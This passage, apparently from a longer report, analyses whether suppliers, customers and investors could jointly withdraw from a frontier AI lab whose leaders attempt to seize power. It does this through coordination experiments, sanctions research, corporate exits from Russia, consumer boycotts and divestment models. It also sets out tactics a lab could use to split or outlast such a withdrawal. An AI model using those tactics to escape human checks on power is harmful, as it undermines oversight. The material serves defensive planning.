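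Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to coordinate is the exception, in laboratories and outside them. They found that participants coordinated more successfully when rewards were larger, mistakes lost them less money, or they had more rounds to learn. Withdrawing together from a rogue lab might offer a large reward, but a supplier that left alone would lose a lot of money, and the partners may have only one chance to coordinate.

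Communication also helped players coordinate. In a two-player game with a safe choice and a better but riskier one, players often failed to coordinate when neither or only one of them could send a message, but these failures disappeared when both could. This suggests that a public pledge by one cloud provider would achieve less than an exchange of promises.

Practice did not always help. Van Huyck and colleagues gave several groups some rounds with no penalty for picking too high a number. Players soon learned to pick 7, but they went back to 1 when the penalty returned. Companies that give up nothing by signing a joint statement of principles may likewise learn little from it about which of them would give up a contract.

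### A test of the private-doubt model

The theory of global games predicts that private doubts will make partners cautious about leaving. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested this in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15.

Each student chose repeatedly between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a prize of 10 to 90 points. Those who chose the prize received it only if enough of the group chose it, and otherwise got nothing. The larger the prize, the fewer students needed to choose it. For a lab's supplier, the safe payment corresponds to keeping the contract and the prize to stopping the lab.

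In some sessions everyone knew the exact prize. In others each student saw a private estimate that could be up to 10 points too high or too low. These are the results for the version that most groups played:

| Safe payment | Prize needed in theory, with private estimates | Prize needed in practice, with private estimates | Prize needed in practice, when everyone knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
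| 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The theory predicted students' choices well when the safe payment was 20. They took the risk only for a prize about twice that size, and at that prize nine or ten of the 15 had to join. When the safe payment was 50, the theory predicted that they would require a prize about 32% larger, but they took the risk for one only 5–10% larger. At that prize only seven of the 15 had to join, and each student was evidently more willing to count on six others than the theory predicts.

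Partners may therefore be somewhat bolder than the theory implies when fewer than half of them are needed. But the evidence is mixed. Heinemann and colleagues mention an experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter in which players settled on the cautious choice that the theory predicts.

Public information made joint action slightly more likely. Groups that knew the exact prize joined at prizes about 2.5 points lower than groups that didn't, which raised the chance of a successful joint move by three percentage points. Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that public information made the outcome less predictable, as some theorists had expected it would. The students had an easier task than a lab's partners would, since nobody disputed the figures they were shown.

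Practice did help in this experiment. Groups that began with the safe payment of 50, when fewer students had to join, later joined at prizes about 5 points lower with the safe payment of 20 than groups that had started with 20. Their earlier successes may have been better evidence of what the group would do than the free practice rounds in Van Huyck's game, because students had to give up a sure payment to join.

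### From two firms to four

Firms in a market with few sellers can sometimes keep prices high without discussing it. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, studied how this depends on the number of firms, using laboratory markets in which each firm decides how much to produce. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded.

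Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran experimental markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs of firms gradually became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive. This is discouraging if a lab has four large suppliers that must act together without talking.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, used a market that comes closer to the problem of backfilling, because the firm with the lowest price took all the customers. The 168 students, who earned about £14 on average, played as firms in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each chose a price from 0 to 100 in every round and had no production costs. In some rounds the firms could first exchange typed messages for a minute, but their promises were not binding.

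| Number of firms | Average selling price without talking | Average selling price with talking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Talking raised the price in all of these markets, and groups of four gained the most from it. With a minute's conversation, eight firms kept the average price above 50, even though the usual formula for cartels implies that they could not collude because the game was too likely to end soon.

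Firms did not always keep their promises. Groups of four that could talk charged the full 100 in about three quarters of rounds, but the price was 1 or less in roughly one round in nine. After a round with a price below 99, groups of four returned to 100 in the next round only 9% of the time, and groups of eight only 1% of the time. Suppliers whose first attempt at a joint withdrawal had collapsed would probably struggle to organise a second.

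Talking helped groups coordinate even after they had to stop. Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four talk in the first part of the experiment but not in the second. The price in the second part averaged 67, compared with about 6 in equally practiced groups that had never talked. So partners that had discussed their response in advance might still act together in a crisis, after their lawyers had told them to stop calling one another.

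Talking would probably achieve less for suppliers than it did for these students, because the students were protecting a profit, whereas suppliers that leave a lab give one up. Competition law might also limit what suppliers could discuss.

### Boycotts that punished sellers but did not move them

Tyran and Engelmann (2002), in *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, studied customer boycotts in small laboratory markets with three sellers and five buyers. When the sellers' costs suddenly rose, they raised their prices, and buyers often responded with a boycott. In one version, buyers voted on whether to boycott, and the majority decision applied to everyone, so nobody could free ride.

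Prices stayed up even then. The boycotts reduced the sellers' profits and left the buyers no better off. Tyran and Engelmann think buyers were punishing price rises they considered unfair, much as Fehr and Gächter's students punished free riders.

Customers might therefore leave a rogue lab out of anger, even if each knew that its own departure would make no difference. Companies are probably less free to act on anger than students, because their managers have to justify the cost to shareholders. Even a boycott that everyone joins may fail to change what the target does. The sellers had a reason to hold out because they had higher costs to cover. Lab leaders who expected to control a country would have a much stronger reason, so customers would have to cut the lab's revenue until it couldn't pay its bills.

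### Offers made one at a time

In theory, a rich lab could pay almost nothing to keep its suppliers by approaching them one at a time. In an experiment published in 2014, Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens tested the original version of this idea, in which a seller pays buyers to sign contracts that keep out a rival.

Sellers who approached the buyers one after another kept the rival out more often than sellers who made all their offers at once, but they had to pay substantial amounts to do it. Buyers were more likely to sign if the payment was higher, even when a token sum should have been enough according to the theory.

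If suppliers behaved like these buyers, keeping them loyal would cost a lab more than it does in theory. In the earlier example with three suppliers, a lab that could spend more than $140 billion paid nothing extra, because no supplier thought refusing was worthwhile. If the suppliers refused anyway, the lab would have to pay two of them $70 billion each. Anthropic's $249 billion would cover that, but would leave much less for chips and salaries.

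Companies that expected to lose everything under the new rulers might hold out longer than students with a few euros at stake, or fear might make them sign sooner. Researchers can't test this directly, because it would be unethical to threaten participants with ruin.

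## Statistical studies of sanctions and of those who break them

Governments threaten one another with serious losses, often through sanctions. An economic sanction is a limit that one country (the sender) puts on trade, lending or aid to make another country (the target) change its behaviour. Governments have used sanctions often enough for researchers to study statistically how many worked, whether extra senders helped, and how much outsiders weakened them by trading with the target anyway.

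### What counts as a success

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, wrote histories of 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had more than one target, goal or phase, so the dataset has 204 observations. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success. A sender that got part of what it wanted with substantial help from sanctions therefore counts as a success (3 × 3 = 9), while one that got everything, but mostly by military force, does not (4 × 2 = 8).

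| Sender's goal | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Releasing a political prisoner is a typical modest demand. By analogy, suppliers would be more likely to get a lab to let in outside inspectors than to get its leaders to resign.

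The scores depend heavily on judgement, as Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), is broader. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe how researchers searched newspapers and news digests for words such as "embargo", wrote a summary of each dispute and coded its features. They found 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Almost half were ordinary trade disputes.

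The success rate of sanctions depends on how success is defined and whether cases with unknown outcomes are included. In TIES, the target gave way at least partly in 27% of all cases, or 37.5% of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes too raises these rates to 41% and 56%.

### Threats that never become sanctions

A government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in to the threat alone. A study limited to imposed sanctions would miss such successes and cover only governments that had decided they could hold out.

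Of the 576 successes in TIES under the broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage. The figures imply that 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat succeeded, compared with 37% of those in which the sender imposed sanctions. Leaving out threats therefore matters, but including them raises the overall success rate only from 37% to 41%.

Studying only imposed sanctions may do more harm to conclusions about why sanctions work. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of threats backed by an international institution. If those threats are frightening, most targets will concede early, and only the most stubborn will go on to face the sanctions. Anyone who looked only at those cases might then conclude that institutions make little difference.

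Neither dataset can include governments that were never threatened because they foresaw sanctions and behaved well. Such cases may matter most for a frontier lab. Leaders who expect their suppliers to leave together might never try to seize power, and nobody would record this as a success. Leaders who went ahead would probably have saved up cash and chips, or have good reason to think some suppliers would stay. Partners should therefore expect withdrawal to be less likely to succeed than the threat of it was.

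### Whether a coalition does better than one sender

The political scientist Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) found that countries were more likely to join sanctions when the country leading them visibly bore costs of its own, because losing money showed that it was serious. In 1981 the United States ended its embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had hurt American farmers. When it then pressed its European allies to give up a profitable pipeline for Soviet gas, they refused.

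In the earlier example with four suppliers, Microsoft was the most willing to leave because it had the smallest contract. On Martin's reasoning, its small contract also makes it the least convincing leader. Amazon or Google would send a stronger signal by leaving first, but each has more to lose by doing so.

Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) found that coalitions imposing sanctions could do worse than a country acting alone. It used the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues had collected up to 1990. Targets conceded less as more countries cooperated, unless an international organisation supported the sanctions, in which case more cooperation went with larger concessions.

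Drezner blames the weakening of coalitions on backsliding, in which governments join sincerely but later change their minds, and a target that expects this will wait. He rejected the possibility that members claim to take part while their companies quietly keep trading, because a larger coalition would then cost the target no more than a small one, and in fact it cost more.

His main example is the American grain embargo that President Carter announced in January 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of it. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina dropped out and signed a five-year deal in April. Australia and Canada also began to sell more, and Soviet grain imports reached a record 31 million tonnes that year. Each country had joined partly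 because the others had, so one departure weakened the others' reason to stay.

Drezner's statistical comparison holds the cost to the target constant, which leaves out the main advantage of a coalition, the extra damage it can do. But his estimates imply that, without an institution, the most cooperative kind of coalition would have to cost the target about 9% of its national income more than a lone sender did to have the same chance of success. Few sanctions cost their targets anywhere near that much. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, excluding Iraq, even the successful ones cost 3.3% on average.

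In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that coalitions succeeded more often than single senders in the first version of the TIES dataset. In the expanded version, Morgan and colleagues report that targets gave way to 51% of multilateral efforts and 31% of unilateral ones.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the cases studied. Hufbauer and colleagues collected mostly prominent disputes, which lasted 6.4 years on average. The average in TIES is 2.4 years, partly because it includes threats and trade quarrels. A coalition that only has to make a threat has little time to break up. The measures also differ, since TIES records whether there was more than one sender, while the older data grade how much help the main sender received.

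Comparing 51% with 31% also ignores every other difference between the two groups. Bapat and colleagues ran a regression with every combination of 18 possible causes of success, 262,143 in all. Having several senders had no consistent effect. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution consistently raised the chance of success, both for threats and for imposed sanctions.

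The two sides therefore agree on institutions. Drezner thinks institutions work mainly by reassuring each member that the others are still committed, and by giving governments an answer to critics at home. A standing agreement among cloud providers might have some of the same effects. Amazon's chief executive could tell shareholders that the company had promised to stop serving a lab under certain conditions, and that Google and Microsoft had confirmed they were keeping the same promise.

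Bapat and Morgan also found that the number of issues in dispute matters. When senders make several demands, the target can split the coalition by offering each sender the concession it cares about most, unless an institution holds the coalition together. A lab could similarly offer one supplier a higher price and another a seat for its safety inspectors. Suppliers would be harder to divide if they had agreed on a single demand beforehand.

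### Patrons and profiteers

Sanctions-busting is trade or aid from third parties that offsets what a target has lost. Hufbauer and colleagues called a government that rescues a target a "black knight". Their standard example is the Soviet Union, which gave Cuba large amounts of aid after the United States imposed sanctions in 1960.

The political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes such patrons from traders seeking profit. In *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, the introduction to his book, he explains that patrons are rare because aid is expensive. A trader needs only a customer who is short of suppliers, while a patron needs spare money and a strong political reason to want the sanctions to fail. China has both in the case of North Korea, whose collapse it fears, and by 2012 it accounted for 84% of that country's foreign trade.

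Iran found such traders in 2012, after the European Union had shut it out of SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Iran sold gas to Turkey for lira, which it used to buy gold. Couriers then flew the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage, since the United Arab Emirates let each visitor bring in up to 50 kilograms. Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

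Turkey belongs to NATO, and the Emirates have been a close military partner of the United States since 1994. Early found that America's closest allies are far more likely than other countries to trade heavily with the targets of its sanctions. Many of them have large, open economies that can easily supply what the target has lost. They also know that Washington will hesitate to punish an ally. After the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa in the 1980s, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan all increased their trade with it for at least some years, although each had limited sanctions of its own.

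The companies most likely to replace the services a lab loses are similarly the ones that already supply it, because their machines run its software and their staff know its engineers. A supplier may also have political protection, since a government that runs its own agencies on Amazon's cloud would hesitate to punish Amazon for keeping the lab as a customer.

*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Early, Cato Unbound, 2014) draws on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. It reports that even one country trading heavily with the target can make sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. For example, a 10% chance of success each year would fall to 7%, and the chance of success within five years would fall from 41% to 30%.

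Aid has a smaller effect on success. An increase of about $230 million a year made success roughly 9% less likely, but it also made the United States 41% more likely to give up. A cut in aid helped the sender by a similar amount, so a target that relies on a patron is vulnerable if the patron loses interest. A lab that relied on one rich investor to survive a boycott would run the same risk.

Most earlier studies had found no clear effect from black knights. They recorded only whether a target had ever received significant help, whereas Early tracked trade and aid year by year. His figures may still overstate the effect of sanctions-busting, because traders presumably prefer large, wealthy targets, which could hold out longer even without help.

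### Western companies in Russia

All this evidence concerns governments, and companies lack some of the reasons governments have for punishing a target. The response of Western companies to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a closer parallel. Governments banned some kinds of business with Russia, but companies had to decide for themselves whether to give up the rest.

At first, companies seemed to be leaving Russia together. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and his team at Yale published a list that graded companies from A, for leaving completely, to F, for continuing business as usual. More than 1,000 companies eventually announced that they were cutting back further than the law required. The list let companies quickly see what their rivals had done, and helped customers and journalists embarrass those that stayed.

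Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani started with 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that owned subsidiaries in Russia, and counted those that had actually sold or closed at least one. By late November 2022, only 120 (8.5%) had done so. Those 120 accounted for about 15% of the group's employees in Russia but only 6.5% of its pre-tax profit, so on the whole the more profitable businesses had stayed. Sonnenfeld's team disputed the study, arguing that many of the supposedly Western owners were really Russian businesses registered in Europe.

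The number of completed exits grew slowly. By 2025 the Kyiv School of Economics had counted about 500 among the more than 4,000 foreign companies it follows, or roughly one in eight. Its list includes companies from China and other countries that never joined the sanctions, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

The gap between announcements and exits is partly a matter of definition. A company that stopped advertising and new investment could appear on the Yale list while its factory kept running. But many companies that meant to leave found it hard, because a sale needed a buyer and permission from the Russian government, which kept making the terms worse. By late 2024 a seller had to accept a discount of at least 60%, and the state demanded a payment worth 35% of the business's value. A seller that bore both would keep about 5% of that value. Reuters calculated in March 2024 that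 leaving had cost foreign companies $107 billion in write-downs and lost revenue.

Some companies then reconsidered. The tobacco company Philip Morris International had said in March 2022 that it planned to leave Russia, but a year later its chief executive admitted that it might never sell its business there. Danone and Carlsberg waited too long, and Russia took control of their local businesses in July 2023, weeks after Carlsberg had announced a buyer. Bruges had treated the German merchants similarly in 1377.

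Partners should therefore be wary of relying on each other's pledges to leave a rogue lab. A supplier might pledge sincerely, under pressure from staff and customers, and then find that ending its contract is expensive. Each supplier would also see the others' announcements long before it could tell whether they had stopped supplying the lab.

### Who took over the business

Even when a company completed its exit, Russia did not always lose much. McDonald's sold its restaurants to Alexander Govor, a Siberian businessman who already ran some of them, and they reopened under a new name within weeks. Renault sold its majority stake in the carmaker AvtoVAZ to a Russian state institute, reportedly for one rouble. Heineken sold its breweries to a Russian manufacturer for one euro. In each case the buyer got a working business for almost nothing, at a large loss to the seller.

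How a lab's partners leave could matter as much as how many of them leave. If a cloud provider sold the data centres that served a rogue lab, the provider would no longer be involved, but the lab would still have its computers. The provider would do more harm to the lab by keeping the data centres and switching the computers off.

Competitors from countries without sanctions filled many of the gaps. Chinese brands grew from less than a tenth of the Russian car market in 2021 to about half in 2023, after most Western, Japanese and Korean carmakers had stopped production or sales. The Chinese carmakers had spare factory capacity and no reason to fear Western customers, who bought few of their cars.

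Western goods also kept reaching Russia through other countries. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, economists associated with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, found in 2023 that exports from the European Union, Britain and the United States to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had risen sharply since the invasion, especially for goods that Western governments had banned from Russia. The increase was small compared with the direct trade Russia had lost. A leasing company could similarly rent machines from a provider that had withdrawn and pass them on to the lab, although a customer using that many chips would be hard to hide.

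### How the threat of penalties changed banks' behaviour

Secondary sanctions penalize third parties for continuing to deal with a sanctioned target. The United States used them against its allies' companies for decades with little success. Hufbauer and colleagues concluded in 2007 that trying to force allies to cooperate seldom worked. In the same Cato Unbound symposium as Early, Eric Lorber argued that they had overlooked a change around 2005, when Washington began to rely on foreign companies' need for its financial system. A bank that has to choose between Iran and the United States will nearly always choose the United States.

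On 22 December 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to cut a foreign bank off from the American financial system if it handled significant payments for Russia's military industry. Turkish banks soon began to refuse Russian payments and close accounts. In January 2024 Turkey exported $631 million of goods to Russia, 39% less than a year earlier. Over all of 2024, its exports to Russia were about a fifth lower than in 2023.

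The fall may have had other causes too, but its timing and exporters' reports of failed payments point to the order. The fall also affected goods with no military use. A bank earns little on a single payment for furniture, so refusing all Russian business makes more sense than checking each transaction and risking its access to dollars.

Chinese banks reacted too, and China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year before. But the effect faded as small regional banks with little American business took over the payments, and exports for all of 2024 were about 4% higher than in 2023. Secondary sanctions thus worked best on those who depended most on the United States.

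Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank that earned about half its 2023 profit in Russia, shows the power and limits of such a threat. It had planned a €1.5 billion deal to move some of its trapped Russian earnings to Austria through a stake linked to the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska. In May 2024 the US Treasury warned that the bank could lose its access to the American financial system. Raiffeisen dropped the deal within days but did not leave Russia.

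A government that could cut Google off from its other customers or its supply of chips could likewise make the penalty for staying with a rogue lab exceed the profit. A small data-centre company with one customer and a foreign owner would be harder to deter, just as China's regional banks were.

### From states to firms

The success rates of sanctions do not carry over to withdrawals from a lab. A country under sanctions usually loses a few per cent of its income and can bear that for years, while a lab could lose half its computing power in a month. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average in Hufbauer and colleagues' data, and Early found that targets without outside help were most likely to give in after four to ten years. A withdrawal that took that long to work would probably be useless. But it could also impose far greater costs than most sanctions do, and severe costs are one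 of the two most reliable predictors of success.

Suppliers of compute are also better placed than most senders. Drezner notes that, for ordinary goods such as grain, trade theory suggests a sender needs more than half of the world's productive capacity to affect the prices a target pays. Few countries have that share of any good, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft together may well have it for the computing capacity a frontier lab could use. A lab also cannot buy a data centre on the open market the way the Soviet Union bought Argentine wheat.

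Differences between lenders and traders should apply to companies as well as countries. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, financial sanctions alone worked in 36% of cases and trade restrictions alone in 25%. Most of the financial sanctions were cuts in government aid, but Hufbauer and colleagues add that political trouble can drive private lenders away without a government order. This fits the earlier conclusion that a rogue lab would find new suppliers more easily than new lenders.

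Backsliding is also a problem among companies, and may be worse than among governments. A government that breaks a promise to its allies damages relations it needs for other purposes, whereas a company that returns to a profitable customer can tell its shareholders that it is doing its job. In Russia, the businesses with the most profit to lose were the least likely to leave, even though their owners were under public pressure and Russia had started a war. A rogue lab would be a much better customer than Russia was for most of these companies, and the accusation against it would probably be less clear.

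Companies also cannot impose secondary sanctions on one another nearly as forcefully as a government can. The comparison with Russia therefore supports relying on partners only if a government is willing to back them and has the legal power to do so, which is uncertain. If the lab's leaders had already won over that government, it could direct the same threats at the suppliers that left.

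## Studies of boycotts and divestment by customers and investors

The companies that left Russia gave up whole businesses. Most of a lab's customers and shareholders would give up far less by leaving, perhaps a subscription or a few shares, but each would achieve almost nothing alone. They can hurt a lab only if enough of them leave and others do not take their places.

### Why people join boycotts

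John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, describe two reasons for a customer not to join a boycott. One person's purchases are too small for the company to notice, and a customer who keeps buying can free ride on those who leave. The chance that one customer's departure will decide the outcome is practically zero, so even great fear of the lab gives a customer no reason to leave.

People join boycotts anyway, and John and Klein explain this by adding psychological motives to an economic model. Someone may feel guilty about paying a company that does wrong, or overrate the difference one customer can make. In *Why we Boycott*, Klein, Smith and John tested motives like these during a boycott of a multinational company that was closing factories. Customers who thought the closures were egregious were more likely to join, though only a minority did. Their decision also depended on whether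 they wanted to make a difference, whether joining would make them feel better about themselves, whether they accepted arguments against the boycott, and how much they would miss the products.

Guilt does not depend on what other customers do, so these boycotters need not wait for one another as a lab's suppliers might. But guilt will only lead customers to leave if the cost is modest. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can move to a rival that charges about the same. Leaving usually costs a business far more, and businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so the customers who could leave most easily account for the smaller share of it.

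### When companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. A quarter of the targeted companies conceded, according to a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott received heavy media coverage, especially if their reputation had already declined.

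King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found reports in five newspapers of 133 boycotts against 189 targets over the same years. Religious complaints prompted 23% of the boycotts and racial discrimination 13%. In one case, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to a Toyota advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses.

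The true success rate is probably below a quarter, because the newspapers would have missed many small boycotts that achieved nothing. The concessions were also small compared with what partners would demand of a rogue lab. Toyota gave up an advertisement, whereas a lab's leaders would have to give up control of a country and might go to prison.

King thinks boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he said in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*. This threat matters much less to leaders who expect to be in power by next year than to leaders who will still need the public's goodwill then.

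### What people say and what they buy

Public anger is a poor guide to how much money a company will lose. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells Latin American food, praised President Trump at the White House. Calls to boycott the company far outnumbered calls to support it on social media and in the news. But Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, although the increase disappeared within three weeks. Sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties and did not fall much in heavily Democratic ones. Latino customers, who are Goya's main market and tend to vote Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

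When supporters buy more because of a boycott, they backfill for the customers who leave. A rogue lab with allies in one political party might attract such supporters, particularly if it could present the accusation as a partisan attack.

Many corporate scandals get no response from shoppers. In *Tax Boycotts*, Asay, Hoopes and Thornock used a survey, shop-scanner data and records of shop visits to study what Americans did after bad news about companies' taxes. They found no convincing sign that people had changed where they shopped or what they bought.

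### Boycotts that added up

Some boycotts do cost a company a large share of its sales. In April 2023 the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and many conservative customers stopped buying the beer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales fell by 28% in the three months after the controversy. More than a year later, according to WSVN, Bud Light had slipped to third place in sales at American shops, behind Modelo Especial and Michelob Ultra. Bud Light's brewer also makes Michelob Ultra, so the company may have kept some of the customers the brand lost.

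The fall in sales in Democratic counties grew over time, although fewer people there had objected to the post. The article in Harvard Business Review suggests that shops and distributors gave Bud Light less space because it was selling badly, which reduced its sales further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft similarly stand between Anthropic and many of its customers, but the parallel is weak because a cloud marketplace can list Claude beside its rivals at almost no cost, while a shop has to remove one beer to make room for another.

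Tesla lost even more. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared monthly car registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters, before and after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Tesla's sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties before the purchase, but that trend reversed afterwards. They estimate that Musk's political activity reduced Tesla's sales by 1 million to 1.26 million cars by April 2025, about 40–45% of what it would otherwise have sold. Almost all the lost buyers chose another company's electric or hybrid car.

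The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trends would have continued if Musk had stayed out of politics, which nobody can check. But comparing Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties gave similar results.

Both companies had offended their own customers, who could easily buy something similar elsewhere. A rogue lab could be just as vulnerable, since rival models do much the same work. But Tesla's losses took two and a half years to build up, and it survived them. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk shares worth up to $1 trillion. Anthropic probably has enough cash to survive losses of the same size.

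### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

OpenAI faced a consumer boycott in early 2026. At the end of February it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, after Anthropic had refused similar terms. An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often as the day before. New downloads fell 13% that day and another 5% the next. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775%.

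Anthropic gained at least some of the users who left ChatGPT. Claude's American downloads rose 51% on 28 February and passed ChatGPT's for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. They had risen 37% the day before, so Anthropic's refusal probably also attracted some people who were not leaving ChatGPT. On 2 March Claude was still the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

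These measurements cover only four days, so they cannot show how many people stayed away. They also do not count cancelled subscriptions, and people who delete the app can keep using the website. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* notes that ChatGPT still had about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide.

OpenAI soon said it would add limits on surveillance to the agreement. This fits King's finding that companies concede when a boycott attracts heavy coverage, though some of OpenAI's employees had also objected. But investors did not seem worried. OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank on 27 February, and the total had grown to $122 billion when the round closed at the end of March.

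### Why a sold share finds a buyer

Investors divest when they sell their stake in a company because of how it behaves. Another investor buys the shares, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and the company loses no money. Divestment can therefore affect the company only by making it harder to raise money later. Economists measure this difficulty by the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors expect for their money.

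The best-known divestment campaign was against apartheid. From the 1970s, American universities and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. In 1999 Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan published a study of how share prices reacted to this campaign, to new laws against investing in South Africa and to companies' decisions to leave. They found little discernible effect on the companies' value or on South Africa's financial markets. They also found weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares after it left.

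One reason was that South Africa accounted for only a small part of these companies' business. An accusation against a rogue lab would concern the whole company. But selling the lab's shares still would not work if enough other investors were willing to hold them.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much of investors' wealth would have to join a boycott to raise a company's cost of capital substantially. In their model, investors who are willing to own a shunned company end up holding more of it than they would like, so they want a higher return for the extra risk. The effect depends on how much money the boycotters control, how large the shunned companies are, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. With realistic figures, they found that divestment raised the cost of capital by less than 0.005 of a percentage point. Raising it by a full percentage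 point would require investors with more than 80% of all wealth to divest.

A simple model of the same kind shows why the effect stays small for so long. Suppose investors expect to earn 5 percentage points a year more from shares than from safe assets. A lab makes up 2% of the stock market, and the risk peculiar to it, measured as a variance, is 2.5 times that of the market. If investors with a fraction f of all wealth refuse to own the lab, the others have to hold 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much of it as before. The extra return they want, in percentage points, is then

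5 × 0.02 × 2.5 × f ÷ (1 − f) = 0.25 × f ÷ (1 − f)

| Share of wealth that refuses | Rise in the lab's cost of capital (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.25 |

Even if half of all investors refused, the lab would have to offer only a quarter of a percentage point more. These figures assume that the remaining investors know about the shares and are free to buy them.

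Some evidence points to a larger effect. In 2009 Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which many institutions avoid, had earned about 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. The risk of lawsuits may explain some of the difference. Tobacco companies have also remained very profitable despite decades of disapproval.

### Selling or voting

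Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared leaving a harmful company with staying and voting to change it. Suppose a company could spend $60 million to prevent $100 million of harm to the public. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $60. If he values each dollar of harm to strangers at a thousandth of a cent, preventing all of the harm is worth $1,000 to him, so he should vote for the change. If he sells his shares instead, the buyer may care even less about the harm.

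"Exit versus Voice" (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) concludes that voting by shareholders gives the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about others. Selling shares and boycotting products do so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting, because the few who do care would lose every vote, but they generally fall short of the best result.

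Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, so those who disagreed with them would have to sell their shares. Selling is a weaker method than voting unless the company needs new money.

### Companies that need new money

A young company that spends more than it earns has to keep finding investors, so a refusal to invest should hurt it more than a sale of existing shares. If it is worth $90 billion and wants to raise $10 billion, it has to give new investors 10% of the company. If a boycott lowered its value to $40 billion, it would have to give them 20%. That would hurt the founders, but the company would still get the money. It would run out of money only if nobody would invest at a price the founders accept.

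That is more likely for a private company than for a listed one, because few investors can supply billions of dollars at once. OpenAI's investors in February were three companies that could easily have discussed the matter. But even in a small group, one rich investor may be enough to rescue a lab by replacing the money that the others withhold.

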